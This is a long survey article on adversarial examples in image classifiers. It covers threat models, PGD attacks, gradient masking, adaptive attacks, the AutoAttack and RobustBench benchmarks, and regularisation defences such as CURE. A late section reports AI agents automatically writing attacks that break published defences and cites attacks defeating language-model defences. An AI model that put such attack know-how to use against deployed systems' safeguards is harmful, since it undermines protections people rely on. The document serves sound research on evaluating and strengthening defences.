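# Certified robustness, ensembling and regularisation as defences against adversarial examples

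## Adversarial examples and the defences built in before an attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Usually the model is a neural network that classifies photographs, and the alteration is a faint pattern spread over the whole picture. A person still sees a cat, but the network labels it a truck. Two groups found the effect independently. Battista Biggio and colleagues showed in 2013 that an attacker could evade support vector machines (an older kind of classifier) and neural networks by solving an optimisation problem. Christian Szegedy and colleagues observed the same fragility in deep image classifiers and named such inputs "adversarial examples" in their 2014 paper. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial that recounts this history, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) add that these perturbations take little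 computation to find but rarely occur by chance unless they are large. A network can therefore do well on noisy pictures and still fail on nearly every picture an attacker has prepared.

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. The network computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the highest score minus the second highest. The prediction changes when the margin falls to zero and another class's score becomes the highest.

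### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to know and how far the input may change. The largest permitted change is the perturbation budget, written ε, and its meaning depends on the norm that measures it. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The usual L∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets the attacker change all 3,072 values in an image, each by at most 8 of the 255 steps of the standard brightness scale. If every value changes by the full 8/255, the perturbation has an L2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 budget of 0.5 for the same images. Robustness figures under the two norms are therefore not comparable.

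A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture and all its parameters. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, or build adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope that they transfer. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a systematic review of provable defences, explains that work on these defences mostly assumes a white-box attacker because this is the strongest opponent. Under its definition, an attack succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class.

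### Distance to the boundary for a linear score

For a linear classifier with two classes, there is a formula for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. The decision depends on the sign of a score, f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight for each input value. If the classifier has two class scores, f is their difference, and its absolute value is the margin. Adding a perturbation δ to the input changes the score by w·δ, and to flip the decision, that change has to cancel f(x).

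In L2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits |w·δ| to ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, and the attacker reaches this limit by pushing along w. The distance to the decision boundary is therefore |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂, where f(x) is the score. In L∞, the attacker's best move is to shift every value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight. A shift of ε per value changes the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, so the distance is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₁.

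If the weights are 3 and 4 and the score is 1, the Euclidean length of the weights is 5, so the L2 distance is 0.2. The attacker lowers the first value by 0.12 and the second by 0.16, which removes 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1 from the score. The absolute weights sum to 7, so the L∞ distance is 1/7, or about 0.143, and the attacker lowers both values by that amount.

An example with two inputs doesn't show what happens in a photograph, which has thousands. Suppose the score is 0.6 and depends on 3,072 values with weights of 0.01 each, some positive and some negative. The absolute weights then sum to 30.72, and the L∞ distance is 0.0195, just under 5/255. Changing one value by 5/255 moves the score by only about 0.0002, a three-thousandth of what the attacker needs, but the attacker can change all the values so that their effects add up. Random noise of the same size does far less because most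 of its effects cancel. If every value moves up or down by 5/255 at random, the score typically changes by about 0.011, which is some 55 times too small. For weights of a given size, the attacker's effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the effect of noise grows only with its square root. High dimension therefore explains much of the gap between the effects of random and deliberate changes.

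For the linear score, the distance to the decision boundary can be calculated exactly, so the best attack and the best proof give the same number. A deep network has no such formula because its slope varies from one input to the next. Its margin alone is also a poor guide to the distance. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary image network, a ResNet-56, around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin starts at 10.2, which seems large, but falls to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07.

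Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack on deep networks, approximates the network as linear for one short step at a time. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss, the error measure that training reduces, with respect to the input values. This gradient shows which way to move each value to increase the loss, much as w does in the linear case. Under an L∞ budget, the attacker moves every value by a fixed step in the harmful direction, then pulls back any value that is more than ε from the original or outside the valid range. This second operation is the projection. The attacker then repeats both from the new point with a fresh gradient. *SDM* (2026), a paper on a rival attack, gives the settings that four adversarial-training methods share: a budget of 8/255, steps of 2/255 and ten iterations. On a linear score, four such steps would reach the worst perturbation in the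 budget. On a network, the search can stall before reaching it, so a failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists. A defence can even cause the failure by making the gradients uninformative, which is called gradient masking.

### Proactive defences and their neighbours

A proactive defence is built into the model before any attack. Detection and input cleaning, by contrast, leave the classifier unchanged. Detection flags or rejects inputs that look suspicious, while input cleaning, also known as purification, tries to remove the perturbation before classification.

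*Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, defines proactive defences as those that alter the model or its learning procedure, and reactive defences as those that act earlier in the processing pipeline. *A Statistical Defense Approach for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2019) instead separates them by timing, with proactive defences applied during design or training and reactive ones added to a finished classifier. Its example of a reactive defence is feature squeezing, which runs the classifier on the input and on a simplified copy and compares the results. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) classifies defences both by whether they are proactive or reactive and by technique, including ensembles of classifiers.

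In computer security, "proactive" has long described defenders who anticipate attacks, and "reactive" those who respond to attacks already seen. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) argues that perturbations within a norm budget are now a familiar threat, so most defences in this literature are reactive in that older sense, however deeply they are built into the model. The survey drops both terms and sorts defences by strategy. Its objection is fair with regard to foresight, since a network hardened against L∞ changes may well have no protection against another kind of attack. But changing a classifier still differs in practice from screening its inputs, and "proactive" here means only that a defence changes the classifier.

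Built-in defences fall into four families. Adversarial training generates attacked inputs during training and trains the network to classify them correctly. Regularisation adds a term to the training objective that penalises sensitivity to the input. Ensembles combine several networks in the hope that one perturbation will not fool enough of them to change the combined prediction. Certified methods give a prediction together with a proof that the class stays the same within a stated distance of the input. Silva and Najafirad (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, treat adversarial training, regularisation and certified defences as three approaches to one robust-optimisation problem. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists ensembles as a separate category, alongside robust training, input transformation, randomisation and certified defences.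 *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) first separates defences that come with a proof from those that do not, then divides the second group into robust training, detection and purification.

These categories overlap. *Adversarial Examples* describes adversarial training itself as a form of regularisation. Randomised smoothing, a certified method, takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input and can be applied to a network that was never designed for it. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* classifies a closely related method, which averages predictions over noise injected into the model, as an ensemble. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) add noise to each picture and then smooth it with a filter that preserves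 edges. This resembles input cleaning, but the network also trains on pictures treated the same way.

### Two bounds on robust accuracy

True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Researchers usually can't compute it for deep networks, so they bound it from above and below.

Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 test pictures correctly without an attack, and an attack within the budget succeeds on 25 of those 80. The network's empirical robust accuracy is then 55%. This is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, because a better attack might break some of the remaining 55 pictures. Suppose a certifier then proves for 40 pictures that no permitted change can alter the correct prediction. The certified accuracy is 40%, which is a lower bound as long as the certifier is sound, meaning that it never certifies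 a prediction that can change. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 40% and 55%, and 15 pictures remain undecided because both the attack and the proof failed on them. Li and colleagues likewise describe attack as overestimating robust accuracy and verification as underestimating it.

The certified lower bound and the empirical upper bound on a network's robust accuracy can be close. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists one network with a proof at an L∞ budget of 8/255. Its certified accuracy is 32.24% and its empirical robust accuracy is 32.64%, a difference of 40 pictures in a test set of 10,000. At the easier budget of 2/255, *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 62.6% certified and 65.8% empirical accuracy for a network trained with SABR, a certified-training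 method. Close bounds give a precise estimate of a network's robustness, but that robustness may still be poor. Even without an attack, the network on the leaderboard classifies only 44.73% of pictures correctly. The two accuracies bound the same quantity only if they refer to the same network, norm and budget.

Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A network may be hard to fool even if no one can prove it, in which case the only available lower bound on its robustness is zero. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, but it is easy to fool if its margins are small.

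### Adversarial training and the score to beat

Adversarial training is the yardstick for every other built-in defence, because it has the best empirical record. It poses training as a contest between two optimisations:

minimise over θ the average, over training pairs (x, y), of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ; x + δ, y)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for a training picture and y for its correct class. The inner maximisation looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss. In practice, PGD or a similar method approximates the inner maximisation and may miss the worst perturbation. Training therefore lowers an underestimate of the worst-case loss, as Brau and colleagues point out, and does not guarantee that the finished network is robust.

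The best-established result on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Its network classifies 73.71% of test pictures correctly under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. The result ranks first on RobustBench, and the 2026 tutorial by Brau and colleagues still cites it as the state of the art, rounded to 74%. Reaching that accuracy took 300 million synthetic pictures and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The paper's scaling law predicts that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%, and that getting there would take on the order of 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

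| Network (CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255) | Unattacked accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Under the strongest attack reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training as of 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stalder and colleagues | 90.12% | 74.32% | 73.00% |

Robust models are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 of the 98 robust models on this leaderboard with undefended networks of the same or the nearest available architecture and found the robust models 7.59 percentage points less accurate on average. Bunzel counts all 98 as adversarially trained, but the largest loss, 54.77 points against the best undefended classifier, matches the one network with a proof of robustness.

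Two newer entries in the table exceed 73.71% under AutoAttack but fall below it under attacks adapted to their designs. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to the trained network of Bartoldson and colleagues, drops from 75.28% to 73.10% when the attacker replaces that operation with a better-behaved approximation to compute gradients. Bunzel, who ranks by AutoAttack alone, names it the most robust model, but RobustBench, which treats AutoAttack and attacks tailored to a defence as complementary, ranks it second by best known robust accuracy. The noise-and-filter network of Stalder and colleagues drops from 74.32% under ordinary AutoAttack to 73.00% under the version that averages over the defence's randomness. That is less than a point behind the leader with about 35% of the training computation, though the result comes from the developers' own evaluation.

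## How a defence without a proof is tested

A research group builds a defence, runs PGD and several other known attacks on it, and finds that the network still classifies 60% of the test pictures correctly. The group infers that the network is robust on those pictures. That inference has three premises:

1. None of the attacks found an adversarial example for these pictures.
2. The attacks worked properly on this network, so they failed because of the network and not because the search broke down.
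3. No other attack permitted by the threat model would have succeeded.

An experiment can show whether the attacks it tried succeeded, but the reported accuracy depends on how the testers combine the results. Suppose a network classifies 100 pictures correctly when nobody attacks it. One attack fools it on pictures 1 to 40, and another on pictures 31 to 70. Each attack alone leaves 60% accuracy, but a real attacker would use whichever one works on each picture, which leaves 30%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, therefore recommend counting a picture as correctly classified only if every attack fails on it.

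It is hard to establish that the attacks worked, because a defence may mask the gradients that many attacks use. No finite set of experiments can rule out a better attack. Athalye and colleagues note that one successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients point an attack in the wrong direction, or give it no direction, although misclassified inputs still exist nearby. Suppose a classifier takes a single number as input and predicts "cat" when its score is positive. The input is 0.50, and the attacker may change it by at most 0.03. The score is 1 for every value up to 0.52 and −1 above that. The slope at 0.50 is therefore zero, and an attack that follows the slope doesn't move, even though the classifier misclassifies 0.525, which is within the attacker's limit.

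If the drop is at 0.60 instead of 0.52, the slope at 0.50 is still zero and the attack still fails, but now no permitted value changes the prediction, so the classifier is robust at this budget. Because the attack fails in the same way in both cases, its failure doesn't show whether the classifier is robust. Failure is much better evidence when the score falls steadily. If the score drops by 0.2 for every 0.01 added to the input, the attack follows the slope to 0.53, the worst permitted value, where the score is still 0.4 and the prediction hasn't changed.

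Attackers need gradients to make the search for adversarial examples feasible. If a model took a single number as input, an attacker could check a thousand values across the permitted range. But a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and trying only the highest and lowest permitted setting of each would take more than 10⁹²⁴ pictures.

Athalye and colleagues trace the problem to three design features, and call the result obfuscated gradients. The defence may contain a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. It may make random choices, so that the gradient differs each time the attacker computes it. Or it may pass the input through a network repeatedly, which can make the gradient shrink towards zero or become very large. Designers may break gradient attacks deliberately or by accident.

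### Adapting the attack to the defence

An adaptive attack is one that the evaluator designs after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how the defence works and no limits except those of the threat model. If the designers then change the defence, the evaluator has to adapt the attack again.

When a defence contains a step with no usable slope, the evaluator calculates gradients with a smooth approximation of that step but checks predictions with the real one. In the example with the drop at 0.52, the evaluator could replace the drop with a steady fall from 1 at 0.50 to −1 at 0.54. This slope sends the search to the right, and the real classifier misclassifies the input as soon as the search passes 0.52. The approximation can be crude because it only has to point the search in a useful direction.

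Thermometer encoding, which Buckman and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2018, shows how much the choice of attack can change a result. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. On a ten-level scale, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and a slight change in colour usually leaves the row unchanged. The designers combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.031, about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% with the designers' own attack, but accuracy fell to 30% when they attacked using a smooth approximation of the encoding, well below the 47% they measured for adversarial training alone. The designers had trained their network against a weak attack, and it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

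To test a defence that uses randomness, the evaluator averages the gradient over many random draws and looks for a perturbation that works on most of them. Xie and colleagues defended a classifier by resizing each picture at random and adding a random border. They tested it on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Under their strongest attack, the classifier was still right on 32.8% of the pictures it had originally classified correctly, and they dismissed an attack over many more random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by averaging, and the figure fell to zero.

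The evaluator also has to choose what the search should maximise. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that many evaluations maximised a quantity whose peak was not a successful attack. Suppose a defence pairs a classifier with a detector. The evaluator gives each candidate input one score for fooling the classifier and another for evading the detector, and the attack succeeds only if both are positive. If the search maximises their sum, a candidate with scores of 10 and −3 beats a candidate with scores of 1 and 1, so the search settles on an input that the detector catches. Running the attack for longer would not help, because even a perfect optimiser would fail. Maximising the smaller of the two scores would fix this.

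### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients. If the attacks were working properly, none of them should occur.

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. An attacker who recalculates the gradient after each small step should do at least as well as one who takes a single large step.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker knows everything that the black-box attacker knows.
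- Accuracy stays above zero when the budget is unlimited. The attacker could then replace the cat with a picture of a truck.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none.
- A much larger budget brings no more successes.

Thermometer encoding showed one of these signs in its designers' own results. Adversarial examples made for another network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

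In cryptography, a system that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a black-box one. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, explain that this rule fails for neural networks because masking can stop a white-box attack without affecting one that needs no gradients from the defended model. They tested nine defences by training a substitute network on each defence's answers and transferring adversarial examples from it. Even against this weaker attacker, seven of the nine gave only a small benefit, improving on an undefended network by less than 25%. Tramèr and colleagues also defeated four of the nine with white-box attacks.

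Some researchers later treated the absence of all five signs as sufficient evidence that a defence does not rely on masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the signs do not cover every case, as Athalye and colleagues had already said of their own list. The one-dimensional drop is easy to find by random sampling because it takes up a sixth of the permitted range. Random sampling could miss a drop that occupies a tiny fraction of a 3,072-dimensional space, even with as many samples as an evaluator can practically take.

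### The re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, including one that proposed a way to detect adversarial examples. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The team's new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the threat models the designers had chosen. The other two used adversarial training, and their claims held, although one had claimed only about 16% accuracy at half the usual perturbation budget.

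Designers became more careful after this. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then selected thirteen defences, including several ensembles, from recent editions of three leading conferences, and defeated all of them. Most added no robustness, since the attacks reduced their accuracy to that of a baseline network.

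Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the thirteen defences, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. They found that designers commonly reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, was designed to mask gradients. It keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change in the input can switch on different units and change the prediction abruptly. The designers of twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

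Tramèr and colleagues defeated all thirteen defences they tested, but they chose them to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not give a failure rate for the whole field. They report on every defence they initially selected, so they did not leave out any that resisted their attacks. They also allow that some of the techniques might improve robustness in another form, but argue that the original tests gave no good reason to believe it.

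### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing an attack for each defence takes time, and two evaluators may design attacks of different strength. AutoAttack avoids both problems by running the same four attacks on every network. These include a black-box attack and versions of PGD with different losses, and an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrate part of the procedure on 50 CIFAR-10 pictures, using one of the robust networks from their leaderboard. Without an attack, the network classifies 46 of the pictures correctly. Under ordinary PGD, it still classifies 29 correctly, or 58% of the 50. One component of AutoAttack fools it on 19 of the 46, and another, run only on the remaining 27, fools it on one more, which leaves 26 correct, or 52%. *RobustBench* also cites a large study in which AutoAttack lowered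 almost all of the robustness figures that the defences' designers had published.

The leaderboard accepts a network only if its gradients are generally not zero, its predictions involve no randomness, and it runs no optimisation loop on the input. These rules closely match the three causes of obfuscated gradients. Croce and colleagues explain that designs that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, unless they come with a proof. They argue that for the remaining networks, one can mostly estimate robustness accurately without adaptive attacks. The rules do exclude some defences. For instance, the noise-and-filter network of Stalder and colleagues would break the rule against randomness.

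RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* is an early edition of the leaderboard, from late 2020. Its uniform test left four defended networks, some of them regularised, with less than 2% accuracy under attack, although each classified at least 89% of ordinary pictures correctly. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual L∞ budget was then 65.87%, about eight points below today's. The current leaders are listed below. CIFAR-100 contains pictures like those in CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes.

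| Pictures | Norm and budget | Unattacked accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

AutoAttack can still miss a weakness in a network that satisfies the rules. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists MeanSparse at 44.78% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.66% for the network it builds on, but an adapted attack lowers MeanSparse's accuracy to 42.25%. The apparent gain was an artefact of the test, as it was on CIFAR-10. Designers can also tune their defences to a fixed set of attacks, so Croce and colleagues invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks on any entry.

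### AI agents as evaluators

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences. They wrote this before language models could read a research codebase and write an attack for it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark of how well AI agents do this work. They searched about 612,000 papers for image defences with public code and got 51 implementations to run. They added 24 exercises from a self-study course, which implement published defences in short, readable code. The agent receives the code and 1,000 pictures, and must return altered versions within the budget. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half its unattacked level.

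*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) gives its latest results in the version presented at the ICML conference in July 2025. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises, whose code is tidy, but only 37% of the real implementations. Claude Opus 4, a language model from Anthropic, broke 79% and 30% respectively. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real implementations.

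Much of the difficulty lies in the programming. In the preprint, the best agent on real code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It ran 31 of the 51 implementations in the form an attack requires, obtained gradients for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13 and finally succeeded against 11. No model defeated any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, an old programming library. Agents also failed at the part that requires insight, because they never found the correct remedy when the gradients existed but pointed the wrong way.

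Carlini and colleagues warn that an agent's success on the benchmark does not prove a defence is broken, since they may have run it with poor settings or in simplified form. An agent's failure is even weaker evidence that a defence works. The newest model in the project's public log, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is more than a year old, so 37% probably understates what agents can do now. *Claudini*, presented at ICML in 2026, reports that AI agents have devised attacks on language models that outperform existing attacks.

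### The evaluator's skill

One objection to all such testing is that the result depends on who does it and the work never ends. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call defences without a proof "best response" strategies to particular attacks. An attacker needs to find only one method that the designers didn't defend against, so whoever deploys the model has to keep watching for new ones.

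Most of the designers whose defences Tramèr and colleagues re-examined knew that they had to adapt their attacks and tried to, but the defences still failed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports attack success rates mostly above 90% against twelve published defences of language models, although the designers had reported rates near zero. Outsiders also have little reason to test any one defence. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers rarely regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, so published attacks tend to cover eight or more. Old defences are also laborious to test. Of the 211 papers with code that Carlini and colleagues shortlisted, they could reproduce only 46, mostly because of outdated libraries and missing documentation. There are more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness, so most proposed defences have probably never been tested by a capable independent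 evaluator.

Adversarial training has held up better under testing. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) criticises it for scaling poorly to large models and not carrying over to other threat models, but accepts that it has remained empirically robust. The 2018 version kept 47% accuracy in the test by Athalye and colleagues and 44.04% under AutoAttack. The network that led the leaderboard in late 2020 is still listed at its original 65.87%, despite a standing invitation to submit better attacks. A newer attack on the CIFAR-100 leader lowered its accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image in 10,000. A stronger attack may yet appear, but these figures have fallen by three points at most, whereas thermometer encoding lost fifty points in its first independent test.

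## Regularisation: training a network to be less sensitive to its input

Regularisation steers training towards networks with some desired property, usually by adding a penalty to the loss. Most regularisers are designed to improve accuracy on new pictures of the same kind as the training pictures. Weight decay penalises large weights. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, which stops the network from depending on any one of them. Label smoothing lowers the target probability for the correct class from 1 to, say, 0.9. None of these methods measures how the network responds to a deliberate change in its input.

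Generic regularisers such as weight decay and label smoothing give almost no protection against attack. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) trained an ordinary ImageNet classifier with a recipe that includes both. It classified 84.19% of unattacked pictures correctly, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero at a budget of 1/255, a quarter of the usual one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a broad comparison of image classifiers, reports that AutoAttack reduced nearly every model without robust training to below 10% accuracy. A regulariser meant as a defence therefore has to penalise sensitivity to the input directly.

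### The worst increase in loss, to first order

Image classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss. A function called softmax turns the class scores into probabilities, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability for the correct class. Write ℓ(x) for the loss on a picture x, and g for its gradient with respect to the input values. For a small perturbation δ,

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + g·δ

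The attacker wants to make g·δ as large as the budget allows. This is the same problem as for the linear score, with g in place of the weights, so the largest increase in loss is ε‖g‖₁ under an L∞ budget and ε‖g‖₂ under an L2 budget. In general, it is ε times the dual norm of g, which is the largest value g·δ can reach when δ has a norm of at most 1.

Suppose each of the 3,072 entries of g has an absolute value of 0.02. These values sum to 61.44, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker add about 1.93 to the loss. A loss of 0.10 would then rise to 2.03, and the probability of the correct class would fall from 90% to 13%.

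This suggests a training objective:

minimise over θ the average of ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖₁

To first order, that sum is the loss at the point an attacker reaches with the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Penalising the dual norm of the gradient therefore approximates adversarial training against FGSM without generating any adversarial examples.

### Where the approximation fails

The approximation ignores the way the gradient changes between x and x + δ. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure what it leaves out. They define γ as the largest error of the linear prediction anywhere within the budget:

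γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − g·δ|

For every permitted δ, the loss then changes by at most |g·δ| + γ. A gradient penalty controls only the first term. A network can keep the penalty low if its loss is flat at the training picture but steep a short distance away, which masks its gradients.

One-step adversarial training fails in practice for this reason, depending on the budget. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that FGSM training on CIFAR-10 gave 74.72% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 2/255, 61.58% at 4/255 and 0.00% at 8/255. The 8/255 network still classified 84.89% of unattacked pictures correctly. Adding random noise before the step avoided the collapse and gave 41.65% accuracy under attack.

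Qin and colleagues found the same with PGD. Networks trained with one or two steps had 0% accuracy under the paper's strongest attack, while those trained with four steps had 45.91%. In the networks with 0% accuracy, γ was on the order of 10, more than four times the loss of a random guess among ten classes. With four or more steps, γ was about 0.1.

High confidence can also make the loss gradient misleading. With two classes and a margin m, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its gradient has length ‖∇m‖ / (1 + eᵐ). To first order, the L2 distance to the decision boundary is m / ‖∇m‖. If the margin is 5 and its slope ‖∇m‖ is 50, the distance is 0.1 and the loss gradient has a length of about 0.33. Multiplying every score by 100 raises the margin to 500 and the slope to 5,000, so the distance is still 0.1, but the loss gradient shrinks to less than 10⁻²⁰⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic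 rounds to zero. An attack that follows this gradient leaves the input unchanged, even though the network is just as easy to fool as before.

### Gradient and Jacobian penalties

Training with the penalty takes two rounds of differentiation, a technique called double backpropagation. Harris Drucker and Yann Le Cun published it in 1992 as a way to improve ordinary accuracy. A forward pass gives the loss, and a backward pass to the input gives g. The training program then computes the norm of g and differentiates that whole calculation with respect to the network's parameters to find how to change them to reduce the norm.

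Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count five passes through the network per batch of images for regularised training, compared with two for ordinary training and eight for adversarial training with three PGD steps. On the same hardware, regularised training took 1.85 seconds, ordinary training 0.75 seconds and adversarial training 2.94 seconds.

From 2015 onwards, several groups used gradient penalties to defend against adversarial examples, with modest results. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, observed that these methods either had not shown significant robustness on complex images or had not been tested extensively.

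A related penalty acts on the class scores instead of the loss. The Jacobian is the matrix of slopes of every score with respect to every input value, and its Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squares of these slopes. In *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022) start from what they call linearised robustness, the margin divided by the length of the margin's gradient. That length can't exceed √2 times the Frobenius norm. To first order, a picture with a margin of 4 and a Jacobian norm of 10 is therefore at least 0.28 from the boundary.

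The Jacobian doesn't shrink when the network becomes very confident, so penalising it avoids the vanishing loss gradient. But dividing every score by 100 reduces the Jacobian a hundredfold without moving the decision boundary, and only the ordinary loss, which favours large margins, counteracts this. The penalty also measures slopes only at the training picture, a limitation it shares with a gradient penalty. Parseval networks and their successors limit the slope everywhere, which makes a proof of robustness possible. Liu and colleagues combine the Jacobian penalty with a second term that shapes the gradients to make predictions easier to interpret. They emphasise the gain against transferred adversarial examples, which are a less demanding test than a white-box attack.

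*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) describes a variant that uses no input gradients. It penalises the network's response along a small set of directions, which it recomputes at each step. For inputs of 784 values, seven of these directions accounted for about two thirds of the adversarial effect, while seven random ones accounted for almost none. Training took as much compute as 2.8 PGD steps. Multi-step adversarial training was still substantially better at large budgets.

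### Curvature regularisation

Curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured it around 100 test pictures and found that a short round of adversarial training reduces it sharply. They wanted to know whether low curvature causes the robustness or merely accompanies it.

Their theoretical argument treats the loss near a picture as quadratic. Let c be the increase in loss that changes the prediction, ‖g‖ the length of the gradient and ν the largest curvature in any direction. The smallest L2 perturbation that fools the network then has a length of at least

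(‖g‖ / ν) × (√(1 + 2νc / ‖g‖²) − 1)

If c and ‖g‖ are both 1, the attacker needs a perturbation of length 1 when there is no curvature. The lower bound on that length falls to 0.5 when ν is 4 and to 0.25 when ν is 24, so two networks with identical gradients can differ greatly in robustness. The bound is exact when the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature. On CIFAR-10, their alignment, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.43 to 0.90 after adversarial training. The formula explains robustness but can't certify it, because a real network's loss isn't quadratic.

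The experimental argument is a penalty that lowers curvature without training on adversarial examples. Curvature regularisation (CURE) compares the gradient at the picture with the gradient a short step away:

minimise the average of ℓ(x) + λ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

Here z is a unit vector along the sign of the gradient, h is the step length and λ is the penalty's weight. Measuring curvature in all 3,072 directions would be too slow, so CURE measures it only along z, because the gradient tends to point where curvature is high. The penalty needs two backward passes, while a strong attack needs about ten. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues started from an ordinary network and applied the penalty for only 20 passes through the training data.

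| Network and training (CIFAR-10) | Unattacked accuracy | Under 20-step PGD, L∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28×10, ordinary | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet-28×10, CURE | 83.1% | 41.4% |
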